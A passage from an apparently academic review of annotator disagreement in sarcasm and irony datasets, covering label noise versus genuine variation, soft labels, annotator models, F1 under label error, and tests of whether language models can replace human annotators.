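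Hasan and colleagues define the model's task as predicting whether a sentence will trigger laughter. For that task, the labels are as accurate as the transcripts. The negative labels are doubtful as labels for humour, however, because nobody checked whether the speaker was joking.

Other datasets treat silence in the same way. *When to Laugh and How Hard?* (2022), which uses a sitcom with prerecorded laughter, states that "a lack of laughter indicates no humor". Prerecorded laughter shows where the producers wanted a laugh, so these labels reflect intention more than an audience's reaction. *StandUp4AI* (Barriere, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) labels laughter word by word in more than 330 hours of stand-up comedy. This locates the laugh more precisely, but most of the words without laughter presumably still belong to a joke.

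Most video sarcasm datasets are labelled by observers, and the datasets differ in how they resolve split votes. In *A Multimodal Corpus for Emotion Recognition in Sarcasm*, Ray, Mishra and colleagues (2022) extended MUStARD with 264 clips they had collected as sarcastic. They moved eight to the non-sarcastic class because at least one annotator had labelled them non-sarcastic. However, they also say that a majority vote decided the final labels. If one dissent is enough, disputed clips end up in the non-sarcastic class and lower the agreement there.

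### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Oprea and Magdy also had three other people judge part of their collection. They chose annotators of the same gender and from the same country to reduce cultural differences. Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators was only 0.36 to 0.39. The table compares the annotators' majority vote with the writers' own labels.

| | Observers: sarcastic | Observers: not sarcastic | Total |
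|---|---|---|---|
| **Author: sarcastic** | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| **Author: not sarcastic** | 50 | 322 | 372 |

The observers missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets and saw sarcasm in 13% of the others. Yet 50 of their 76 disagreements with the authors (66%) concern non-sarcastic tweets, because there were four times as many of them. At these error rates, non-sarcastic tweets account for most of the disagreements whenever less than 31% of a collection is sarcastic, but they would account for only 31% of the disagreements in a half-sarcastic collection (own calculation). A researcher who finds that most disputed items are non-sarcastic therefore can't conclude that the absence of sarcasm is harder to judge.

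If the author's intention determines the correct label, all 76 disagreements are the observers' errors, but not all of them are careless. If the three observers had made independent mistakes, the majority's error rates would imply that each recognised about 64% of the sarcastic tweets and 77% of the others. Two such observers would have a kappa of 0.12 (own calculation). The actual kappas were three times as high, so the observers must often have misread the same tweets in the same way. They may have lacked the same context, or shared a definition of sarcasm that the tweets' authors did not.

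### Noise or variation

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise assume that each clip has one correct label and that annotators disagree because they are inattentive or the guidelines are vague. Their remedies are clearer guidelines, training, and adjudication, in which someone settles the disputed cases. According to *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023), disagreement can indicate errors "in settings where only one label can be correct".

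Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that language often allows more than one defensible reading. For example, if someone answers "Everything ok?" with "I'm just mad at my agent," one reader may take this as a yes and another as a no. Plank calls such differences human label variation, because "disagreement" suggests that the views can't all be right. Slips of attention are still errors. Plank wants researchers to publish every annotator's labels and to use the variation instead of removing it by majority vote.

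The most serious problem with the noise view is that annotators who follow the same rule can agree more without labelling more accurately. Ray and colleagues also had annotators relabel the emotions in MUStARD. In the earlier labels, the implied emotion was "happy" in 62 of the 345 sarcastic clips and "neutral" in 90. In the new labels, no sarcastic clip had either as its implied emotion. Ray and colleagues call these changes corrections, and some surely are. But they also hold that a sarcastic remark that seems positive must have a negative feeling behind it, and they added a new label, "ridicule", during the work. If the annotators shared this theory, they would have avoided "happy" even for a character affectionately teasing a friend.

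The variation view has the opposite problem, because careless labels can be mistaken for different readings. Suppose 200 of 1,000 clips are sarcastic, and two attentive annotators label all 1,000 correctly. A third doesn't watch the clips and marks a random fifth of them "sarcastic". The vote will be split on about 320 clips (own calculation), and these will look ambiguous in a dataset that keeps every vote, although everyone who watched them agreed. If the third annotator instead answers "not sarcastic" every time, the vote is split on exactly the 200 sarcastic clips, so people appear to disagree only about sarcastic clips.

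Plank acknowledges that researchers need to separate errors from real variation, and considers this problem largely overlooked.

### What training changes

Training annotators should raise agreement on new clips and make the labels more accurate if most disagreement is error. If most of it comes from different readings of the clips, training may still raise agreement, but only by persuading annotators to adopt the same reading.

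MUStARD offers little evidence on whether its annotators' disagreements were errors or different readings. Kappa rose from 0.15 to 0.23 after the two students discussed 20 videos, but the whole rise could come from settling those 20 disagreements. Castro and colleagues write that the students then "re-annotated the videos", which could mean the 20 or the whole batch, so we don't know whether the discussion changed how they labelled any other clip.

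The Ghent emotion study is more informative. Du and colleagues had their three students spend four hours labelling clips together, taking turns to lead the discussion. The students then worked alone to relabel 30 clips they had labelled before the training. These were probably the clips they had not discussed, since they had discussed 64 of the 94 in the collection. The table shows the students' agreement on valence, rated on a five-point scale. The graded alpha gives large differences more weight than small ones.

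| | Transcript | Sound | Silent picture | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa before | 0.325 | 0.300 | 0.105 | 0.307 |
| Fleiss' kappa after | 0.437 | 0.337 | 0.342 | 0.315 |
| Graded alpha before | 0.702 | 0.700 | 0.414 | 0.542 |
| Graded alpha after | 0.698 | 0.567 | 0.528 | 0.705 |

Kappa rose most for the silent picture, where it had been lowest. Part of that rise may be due to chance, since kappa had been 0.19 across all 94 clips and was unusually low for these 30. The graded alpha fell for the sound, possibly because one student had begun to give more extreme ratings.

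Du and colleagues also measured how far each student's ratings of one version of a clip were from the same student's ratings of another. After training, these distances varied less between students for four of the six pairs of versions, and more for one. Du and colleagues see the reduced variation as a loss of perspectives and recommend only moderate training.

It is less clear that the students got better at reading faces. If they had, we might expect their ratings of the silent picture to move closer to their ratings of the full clip. Instead, the typical distance between the two grew slightly, from 1.02 to 1.12 points. More extreme ratings could also explain this increase, and no comparison group relabelled the clips without training. Still, the result fits the idea that the students adopted a shared convention at least as well as the idea that their perception improved.

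*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) deals with the same ambiguity in video labelling when annotators start from AI-suggested labels. Higher agreement could mean that annotators mark the start and end of events less arbitrarily, or that they have stopped expressing real differences. The study therefore also examines how varied the labels are and how annotators edit the suggestions.

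### Recording doubt

Some projects let annotators express doubt instead of removing it through training. In *Human and System Perspectives on the Expression of Irony*, Maladry, Cignarella and colleagues (2024) used tweets that earlier annotators had labelled ironic while hashtags such as #irony were visible. They removed the hashtags and had four people rate 200 of the tweets on a seven-point scale from not ironic to ironic, with "not sure" in the middle.

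On average, the four annotators no longer recognised irony in 29% of the tweets. The earlier annotators had thought the hashtag essential in 52% of the tweets, so people seem to struggle to imagine how a remark would come across without information they already have.

The scale captured doubt that a yes/no question would have hidden. One annotator rated all roughly 2,400 tweets and chose one of the three middle answers for 22% of them (own calculation). The scale also helps interpret disagreements. Ratings of 4 and 5 fall on opposite sides of Maladry and colleagues' line between "not ironic" and "ironic", but they probably reflect the same uncertainty. A 1 and a 7 are more likely to reflect different readings. However, some annotators preferred the ends of the scale and others the middle, so one person's 5 may express as much confidence as another's 7.

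It is doubtful that the scale improved agreement. Maladry and colleagues report an alpha of 0.89 for the seven-point scale and 0.74 for the same answers reduced to yes or no. The second figure can't be right, because the four annotators called between 110 and 158 of the 200 tweets ironic, and with totals that far apart alpha could not exceed 0.70 (own calculation). The average Cohen's kappa they report for the yes/no version, 0.38, is at least possible.

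In *Yor-Sarc*, three annotators labelled each item as sarcastic or not. For the 73 of 436 items on which they disagreed, the dataset records the share of "sarcastic" votes, 1/3 or 2/3, as a soft label. The annotators labelled 200, 179 and 135 items sarcastic. A debriefing showed that they recognised the same signs of sarcasm but required different amounts of evidence before calling an item sarcastic.

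The figures support this explanation more strongly than the paper suggests. In 67 of the 73 split votes, either only the most lenient annotator said "sarcastic" or only the strictest did not, which fits a single order of strictness (own calculation from the annotators' totals and pairwise agreement). The paper reports 42 disagreements between these two annotators in one direction and 27 in the other, but its totals imply 67 and 2.

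A soft label of 2/3 in this dataset therefore usually means that the strictest annotator said no, not that a third of Yorùbá speakers would hear the remark as sincere. Three annotators with other thresholds would produce different soft labels. The annotators noticed the same things but applied different thresholds, so these splits are neither errors nor different readings.

The totals also bear on whether people agree less when sarcasm is absent. *Yor-Sarc* reports unanimous votes on 85.5% of the sarcastic items and 81.5% of the others, but the totals imply about 73% and 90% (own calculation), mainly because the strictest annotator rejected some 45 items that the other two accepted. If the totals are correct, these annotators agreed less when sarcasm was present.

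### Labelling the same item twice

Someone who gives the same clip a different label a month later probably didn't have a settled view both times. Repeat labelling therefore gives a rough idea of how much disagreement between people comes from individual inconsistency. In the English tweets that Mozetič and colleagues analysed, individuals changed their own label 22% of the time, while two people disagreed 32.5% of the time. If the tweets in both comparisons were similar, the gap of about ten percentage points reflects lasting differences between annotators.

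Having annotators label the same items twice overstates their consistency if they remember their first answers. It also can't catch a person who always clicks "not sarcastic", because that person is perfectly consistent. And a changed label isn't always a mistake, since someone may honestly hear an ambiguous remark differently a month later.

### Asking for reasons

Annotators' written reasons for a label can show whether it is a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a text task in which annotators decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators gave each of 500 items one or more labels and wrote a sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, each annotator judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

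Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own reason for it. By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, counting each label once per item (own calculation from the published counts). Removing the reasons that their own writers no longer accepted raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. The items still had 1.5 different labels each on average, so much of the variation remained. Keeping only the reasons that most of the other annotators accepted instead raised alpha to 0.69, but this is partly because that rule removes unpopular labels.

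Whether a label counts as an error or a valid reading can depend on who judges the reason for it. In one item, a text says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the annotators had to decide whether this contradicts the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator said it did, because the text mentions cents and not dollars. That annotator later rejected this reason, but two of the three others accepted it.

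The annotators had also read everyone else's reasons before judging their own, so some may have been persuaded instead of noticing a mistake. The procedure is also slow, taking about 41 hours per annotator for 500 short texts.

Annotators' reasons can also help show where a disagreement comes from. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) finds that annotators who give the same kind of reason usually choose the same label. But it is easier to explain why something is sarcastic than why it isn't. Maladry and colleagues asked annotators to mark the words that made a tweet ironic, but only in tweets they had labelled ironic. An annotator who answers "not sarcastic" may have nothing to point to, and a careful annotator who writes "I noticed nothing" would be hard to distinguish from a careless one.

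### Modelling the annotators

A third approach uses only the labels to estimate how accurate each annotator is. The classic model, from Dawid and Skene (1979), assumes that every clip has one true label and that each annotator has a fixed sensitivity and specificity. The calculation can start from the majority vote, which gives a first estimate of each annotator's error rates. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each clip is sarcastic, re-estimates the error rates from these probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge.

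The result can overrule the majority. Suppose a fifth of the clips are sarcastic. Annotator A recognises 60% of them and mislabels 2% of the others, while B and C recognise only 30% and mislabel 20%. If A alone calls a clip sarcastic, the two possibilities have these weights:

sarcastic: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.059

not sarcastic: 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.010

The clip is therefore sarcastic with a probability of about 85% (own calculation with invented rates). In this model, the person who always clicks "not sarcastic" has no effect on the result, because that answer is equally likely for both kinds of clip.

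Plank places this model among the methods that allow only one answer per item. If a minority of annotators consistently understand a kind of deadpan humour that the others miss, the model will rate the minority as inaccurate. It also assumes that annotators make independent errors once the true label is fixed, which was clearly not the case for the observers in iSarcasm. If it were applied to their labels, it would probably treat what most readers perceive as sarcasm as the true label, even where the author meant something else.

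Newer models are designed to allow for several readings. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates each annotator's competence and whether groups of annotators consistently give different labels, so it doesn't treat a group's shared reading as error. But *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that label variation may depend more on how individuals respond to particular items than on characteristics such as age or gender.

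*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates disagreement into parts due to the difficulty of the item, the tendencies of each annotator and alignment between particular annotators. In its case study, stable tendencies and alignments mattered more than random error. Much of the disagreement was therefore not simple inattention, but some of it could still be error, because two annotators can align when both have misunderstood the instructions.

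A model can't tell from the labels alone whether annotators share an insight or a misunderstanding, because both produce the same pattern. *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* (2020) describes a design that adds outside evidence. Six listeners label each tweet, three who share its author's background and three who don't, and the researchers compare both groups' labels with what the author intended. If the first group is right more often, the difference probably comes from background knowledge, and the second group's labels are misreadings of the author, though they are still accurate evidence of how the tweet comes across to people like them.

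## Scoring models against labels on which people disagree

A sarcasm model that makes no mistakes can still score low, because researchers compare it with human labels, some of which are wrong. For example, if the labels come from one annotator who recognises 80% of sarcastic clips (a sensitivity of 0.8) and wrongly calls 0.9% of the others sarcastic (a specificity of 0.991), the model is marked wrong on every clip the annotator mislabels.

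The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of clips the model calls sarcastic that also have a "sarcastic" label. Recall is the share of clips with a "sarcastic" label that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

True positives (TP) are clips that both the model and the annotator label sarcastic, false positives (FP) are clips that only the model labels sarcastic, and false negatives (FN) are clips that only the annotator labels sarcastic. The table shows the results for a model that labels every clip correctly (own calculation).

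| | 1,000 clips, 50% sarcastic | 10,000 clips, 0.25% sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic, and labelled so (TP) | 400 | 20 |
| Sarcastic, but the annotator missed it (FP) | 100 | 5 |
| Not sarcastic, but labelled sarcastic (FN) | 4.5 | 89.8 |
| F1 against this annotator | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| F1 against a majority of three such annotators | 0.95 | 0.90 |

In the second collection, which has 25 sarcastic clips, the annotator wrongly labels another 90 as sarcastic, and each of these counts as a miss by the model.

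Majority voting removes most of these false alarms if annotators make independent errors, because two of them rarely mislabel the same clip. The false-alarm rate falls from 0.9% to 0.02%, and the share of sarcastic clips recognised rises from 80% to 90%. But voting can't remove shared errors. If a third of each annotator's false alarms are on clips that mislead everyone, F1 in the second collection is only 0.57 (own calculation). A less accurate model that mislabels the same clips could score higher.

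Human experts face the same problem. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, consider an expert who chooses the majority label with probability p on every item, when a share m of the items is positive. The expert's expected accuracy is p, but the expected F1 is

F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p).

A person who matches the label on 90% of positive items and 90% of negative items would have an F1 of 0.90 if half the items are positive, but only 0.15 if 1% are. So a low F1 on a rare label is weak evidence that a model is poor, unless we know what a competent person would score on the same labels.

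### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

A model can score higher than the agreement between annotators, which researchers often treat as the upper limit. In the example above, the perfect model has an F1 of 0.88 in the half-sarcastic collection and 0.30 in the other. For two annotators like the one in the example, F1 against each other is only 0.79 and 0.15 (own calculation). F1 between two annotators equals their positive agreement.

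A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, because two annotators can disagree when either is wrong, whereas a perfect model disagrees with an annotator only when that annotator is wrong. If there are two possible labels and annotators are each right on 80% of clips, with independent errors, they agree with each other on 68%. A perfect model agrees with each annotator on 80%, and a model that is right on 90% of clips, also with independent errors, agrees with each on 74%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes accuracy against the unseen true label from agreement with human labels, and notes that many benchmarks have confused the two.

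*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested the claim with simulated annotators who followed the same rule but applied it with a lot of randomness. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled 100 test items. A simple model trained on these labels had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other. The model scored higher because it always gave the likelier answer, while the annotators sometimes gave the other one. No model could have done much better, since even the best possible predictions would match an annotator on only about two thirds of the items (own calculation).

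In further simulations, the model still scored above human agreement under many conditions, including when the two annotators had different thresholds for saying "yes". It scored below human agreement when the annotators relied heavily on information that the model lacked. A sarcasm model that reads only the transcript lacks such information if the annotators heard the voice.

A model can also get a low score because it is right and the annotators share a mistake. In iSarcasm, where writers labelled their own tweets, a model that always identified the writer's intention would have an F1 of only 0.62 against the majority vote of the three outside readers (own calculation from the published counts).

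Even when a model exceeds human agreement, the comparison is often unfair to people, because researchers tend to compare the model with a majority vote but the annotators with each other. In the half-sarcastic collection, a fourth annotator with the same error rates as the other three would score 0.84 against their majority vote, above the 0.79 between two individuals (own calculation). A model no better than these annotators would therefore seem to outperform them. A fair comparison uses the same labels to score the model and a person who did not take part in the vote.

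The real limit on a model's accuracy depends on how annotators' answers to each clip are distributed. If 70% of annotators would call a clip sarcastic, the best prediction still disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 30% of the time. A few labels per clip give a poor estimate of this limit. Three annotators would all agree on such a clip 37% of the time, making it look unambiguous, and the unavoidable error estimated from their votes would average 21% instead of 30% (own calculation).

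Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimated how much error is unavoidable on GoEmotions, a text dataset with about 3.4 annotators per item. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimates ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. Estimates of how much of an existing model's error was unavoidable ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. The only claim that survived all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable. A similar pattern appeared in datasets of offensive and ironic text.

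### Separate scores for agreed and disputed questions

If people disagree, researchers can score a model on how well it reproduces the spread of their answers. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, did this for some questions and used ordinary labels for others. They studied 300 TikTok posts related to the 2024 state election in Saxony, Germany, all of which TikTok had removed. People answered five yes/no questions about each post: whether it was political, whether it concerned Saxony, whether it was intolerant, whether it mainly aimed to amuse or provoke ("hedonic" entertainment), and whether it encouraged reflection ("eudaimonic" entertainment).

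Ruiz and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each question and split the questions at 0.667. For the two above this threshold, they calculated F1 against the majority answer. For the other three, they compared the share of "yes" answers from people with the share from a model's five runs.

They used two measures for this comparison. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the two shares. If three of five people call a post intolerant and the model does so in all five runs, the shares are 0.6 and 1, and the Brier score for that post is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the two distributions of answers, P and Q, with their average, M:

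JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the possible answers. In the example, P is 60% "yes" and 40% "no", Q is 100% "yes", and M is 80% "yes" and 20% "no". With logarithms to base 2, JSD is about 0.24 bits. Both measures are 0 for a perfect match.

The study tested three sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, two families of models that process images and text. The sizes are in billions of parameters (B), the adjustable numbers in a model. Higher is better for F1, and lower is better for the other two measures.

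| Question | Alpha | Measure | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.81 | F1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Saxony | 0.74 | F1 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Hedonic | 0.55 | Brier | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| | | JSD | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Intolerant | 0.48 | Brier | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
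| | | JSD | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Eudaimonic | 0.38 | Brier | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| | | JSD | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The largest models scored at or near the top on the agreed questions, but the middle-sized ones came closest to people's answers on intolerance. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them more confident, so their five runs vary too little. They conclude that size alone does not determine how well a model reflects human disagreement. The table supports this, although the largest Qwen model did best on both entertainment questions.

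It is less clear that any of the models captured the spread of opinion. Answering "50%" for every post gives a Brier score of at most 0.25. On the two entertainment questions, eleven of the twelve scores are 0.25 or worse (own calculation).

The middle-sized models may also have led on intolerance simply because they answered "yes" less often than the others. If few posts were intolerant, a model that seldom answers "yes" would do well without identifying which posts divide people. Dividing each model's recall by its precision on the political question shows how readily it answered "yes" there. In both families, the middle-sized model did so least often and the smallest most often, which matches their order from best to worst on intolerance (own calculation from the published figures).

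The paper does not report how common each label was, which also makes the split by alpha hard to interpret. An alpha of 0.48 for intolerance could mean that two people disagreed on 26% of posts, if half the labels were "yes", or on only 5%, if 5% of the labels were "yes" (own calculation). In the second case, the question would be in the disputed group mainly because the label is rare. With two annotators per post, always answering "no" would then give a Brier score of 0.04, better than that of any model in the table.

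A cut-off on alpha can class a question as disputed even when judgements on it match more often than on a question classed as agreed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' test of whether AI models judge chatbot answers the same way in six languages provides an example. On one set of answers, Claude Haiku 4.5's judgements of whether the chatbot had refused matched 99.4% of the time, but alpha was 0.16, so a cut-off of 0.667 would class the question as disputed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgements of whether the chatbot had explained itself matched only 91.9% of the time, but alpha was 0.80, so the same cut-off would class that question as agreed. Researchers who want to separate questions by how often people disagree should use the rate of disagreement, or sort individual items by how the votes split.

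### What happens when researchers drop contested clips

Models can be scored only on clips with a unanimous label, as Scott and colleagues did for MuSaG, the German satire dataset. They report the average of the F1 scores for "sarcastic" and "not sarcastic", in percent. The table gives some of these scores. The human scores for all statements were calculated from the published differences.

| Who or what judged | Input | All 214 | Unanimous 155 |
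|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Transcript and sound | 86.91 | 92.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Transcript, sound and video | 83.38 | 91.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | Transcript | 83.28 | 87.76 |
| People | Transcript | 82.30 | 86.14 |
| People | Sound | 83.72 | 87.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sound | 66.95 | 66.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Sound | 66.45 | 68.50 |

Most scores rise, as we would expect if unanimous statements are easier. But the two models that judged from sound alone swap order. The gap between them is at most about two points both times, or a few statements, so we can't say which is better.

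One of the paper's findings also depends on the disputed statements. Adding video to the transcript and sound lowered Gemini's score by 3.5 points across all statements, which Scott and colleagues tentatively attribute to video distracting from more informative cues. On the unanimous statements, the difference is 0.3 points. Either video hurts the model's performance mainly on statements people disagree about, or the 3.5-point drop is partly due to chance.

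The gap between people and models on sound alone is much more robust. It is 17 points on all statements and 19 on the unanimous ones, even if we take the better model in each case.

Dropping contested clips changes how common each label is, as well as how difficult the clips are to classify. In MuSaG, it raises the share of sarcastic statements from 56% to 62%, because the annotators disagreed more often about statements that the majority labelled non-sarcastic. For a model that always answers "sarcastic", F1 on that label would rise from 0.72 to 0.76 (own calculation).

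The effect is much larger when a label is rare. In MUStARD's first batch, keeping only the clips on which the two students agreed would remove 108 of the 118 that at least one of them called sarcastic, leaving ten sarcastic clips in a test set of almost 5,800 (own calculation from the reconstructed table).

Elangovan and colleagues recommend keeping all items and reporting scores separately by level of agreement. They used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, and compared three other radiologists with several AI models. For recognising medical devices such as tubes, the three radiologists had an F1 of 0.93 overall and Gemini 3 had 0.78. The gap was larger on X-rays where the five labellers had been unanimous (0.98 against 0.76). Where the labellers had split three to two, Gemini 3 was slightly ahead (0.75 against 0.72).

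Such breakdowns need enough positive items in each group. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 had almost the same overall F1 as the radiologists (0.66 against 0.68) but was far behind on the unanimous X-rays (0.35 against 0.70). Elangovan and colleagues take this as a sign that disputed labels had hidden the model's weakness. But only 3.7% of the 162 unanimous X-rays, or six images (own calculation), were positive. It is therefore essential to report the size and prevalence of each group, as they recommend.

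### How many annotators a soft label needs

If three of five annotators call a clip sarcastic, its soft label is 0.6, but another five might have produced 0.4 or 0.8. Researchers would need about 92 annotators for this clip to estimate, to within ten percentage points and with 95% confidence, the share of the wider population that would call it sarcastic (own calculation, assuming the true share is 0.6).

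Comparing models takes far fewer annotators per clip if there are many clips. Let p be the true share of people who would call a clip sarcastic, q the model's prediction and n the number of annotators. The expected Brier score is then

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n.

The second term comes from the random choice of annotators and is the same for every model. With p = 0.6 and five annotators it is 0.048, so a perfect prediction of 0.6 scores 0.048 on average, while a prediction of 1 scores 0.208. Over enough clips, the better model gets the lower score even with two or three annotators per clip, but every model's average score overstates its error.

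JSD does not separate in this way. With a single annotator per clip and a true share of 0.6, a model that predicts 0.66 gets a slightly better average score than one that predicts 0.6 (own calculation). The distortion shrinks with more annotators, but it is a reason to prefer the Brier score when there are few.

The 2025 edition of Learning with Disagreements, a competition for models that predict the spread of human answers, included sarcasm and irony in text. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of 15 teams. In the sarcasm data, four to six people rated how sarcastic a reply was from 1 to 6. In one example, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four people rated it 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the soft label, the share of people who chose each rating, is 50% for 1 and 25% each for 2 and 3.

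For these ratings, the competition used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move along the scale to turn the prediction into the soft label. If a model puts all its probability on 1, a quarter of it has to move one step and another quarter two steps, so the distance is 0.75. If the model puts all of it on 6, the distance is 4.25 (own calculations).

The winning system had an average distance of 0.746 on sarcasm, against 1.170 for a baseline that always predicted the same typical distribution. For irony, where about five people gave a yes/no answer on each item, the system's predicted share of "ironic" answers was off by an average of 21 percentage points, against 26 for the baseline (own calculation from the published distances). Some of this error is unavoidable, because with five annotators even a model that predicted the true share exactly would be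 off by an average of 12 to 19 points where that share is between 10% and 90% (own calculation).

The teams also predicted how each annotator would answer. For irony, only the winning system was significantly better than always giving the most common answer, with an error rate of 28.9% against 31.6%. Systems that did well usually used annotators' earlier answers, and the test included no new annotators. Leonardelli and colleagues therefore caution that the test does not show how well the systems would predict such people's answers.

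### Whether a model can replace an annotator

If models match people's labels well enough, researchers may want to use them as annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a test for this. It leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as that person does. The test gives the model a set margin because models are cheaper than human annotators. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the annotators.

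That test needs the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and recalculates alpha, repeating this on many random samples of the items. The model passes if there is significant evidence, at the 5% level, that replacing a person raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by no more than 10%.

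Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video. With their standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, and 95 passed with the best prompt for each combination. Results depended heavily on the task, and about 100 items were often enough.

One image dataset also had reliable correct answers, so the test's results could be checked against accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

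The test becomes uninformative when human agreement is low. If one of the three labels in a panel is random, two of the three pairs agree only by chance, so alpha falls by about two thirds. A model that answers at random should fail when human alpha is 0.20, because the loss of 0.13 exceeds the margin of 0.08, but it can pass when human alpha is 0.10, because the loss of 0.07 is within the margin of 0.09 (own calculation). Omar and colleagues found in simulations that random models began to pass when alpha fell below about 0.1, and they recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2.

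This limit rules it out for some of the material discussed here. The irony dataset in the study has an alpha of 0.20, right at the limit. The only video dataset, in which people say which of two generated videos they prefer, has an alpha of 0.04. MUStARD's first batch, at about 0.15, would also fall below the limit.

A pass also doesn't show that the model's labels are correct, because a model can pass by preserving what annotators have in common, including their shared mistakes. For studies of disagreement itself, Omar and colleagues suggest a stricter version of the test that also fails models that raise agreement too much.

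### Which differences between models survive

Label errors that are unrelated to the models' own errors make the models look more alike, but do not change their expected order. If a share e of yes/no labels is wrong and a model's true accuracy is a, its expected score is

e + (1 − 2e)a.

Every difference in accuracy is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels. With 10% wrong labels, a true gap of ten points appears as eight, and with 20% it appears as six. At 20%, researchers need nearly three times as many clips to detect the gap as reliably as they would with error-free labels (own calculation).

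*SarcasmReasoner* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both large and small differences on which to test this. Li, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles text, sound and video, to explain the content of a clip in all three forms before classifying it as sarcastic or not. Its average F1 for the two labels rose from 54.6% to 72.1% on MUStARD++, an extended version of MUStARD, and from 52.2% to 77.1% on MCSD, a collection of Chinese stand-up comedy. About half of each dataset is sarcastic, so neither label is rare enough to be a problem.

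Gains of 17 and 25 points are too large to explain by sampling error, and label errors unrelated to the models would make the gains look smaller than they are. The gains are therefore good evidence that training made the model much better at predicting these datasets' labels. They are weaker evidence that it got better at recognising sarcasm, since it may also have learned the annotators' habits.

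The smaller differences on MUStARD++ are inconclusive. The three versions that Li and colleagues compared after successive stages of training scored 69.1%, 70.2% and 72.1%, and none was significantly more accurate than another. The best scored two points higher than a support vector machine, a much older and simpler classifier. With about 180 test clips, the 95% interval around a score of 72% is about 6.5 points in either direction (own calculation). Two points correspond to roughly four clips, so a handful of disputed labels could reverse the order.

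More clips would reduce the sampling error, but not the error that arises when models share the annotators' mistakes. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. A model that is right on 95% of clips, with errors unrelated to those in the labels, scores 86%. A model that makes exactly the annotators' mistakes is right on only 90% of clips but scores 100% (own calculation). To rank these two models correctly, researchers need labels from another source, such as the speaker's own account of what they meant.

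Some clips have no clear right answer. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a comedian admits wanting to lecture others but describes holding back. The dataset's label is "sarcastic". Two versions of the model detected the exaggerated delivery but classified it as ordinary comic exaggeration, which counted as an error. The third classified the clip as sarcastic, which counted as correct, although some viewers would probably agree with the other two.
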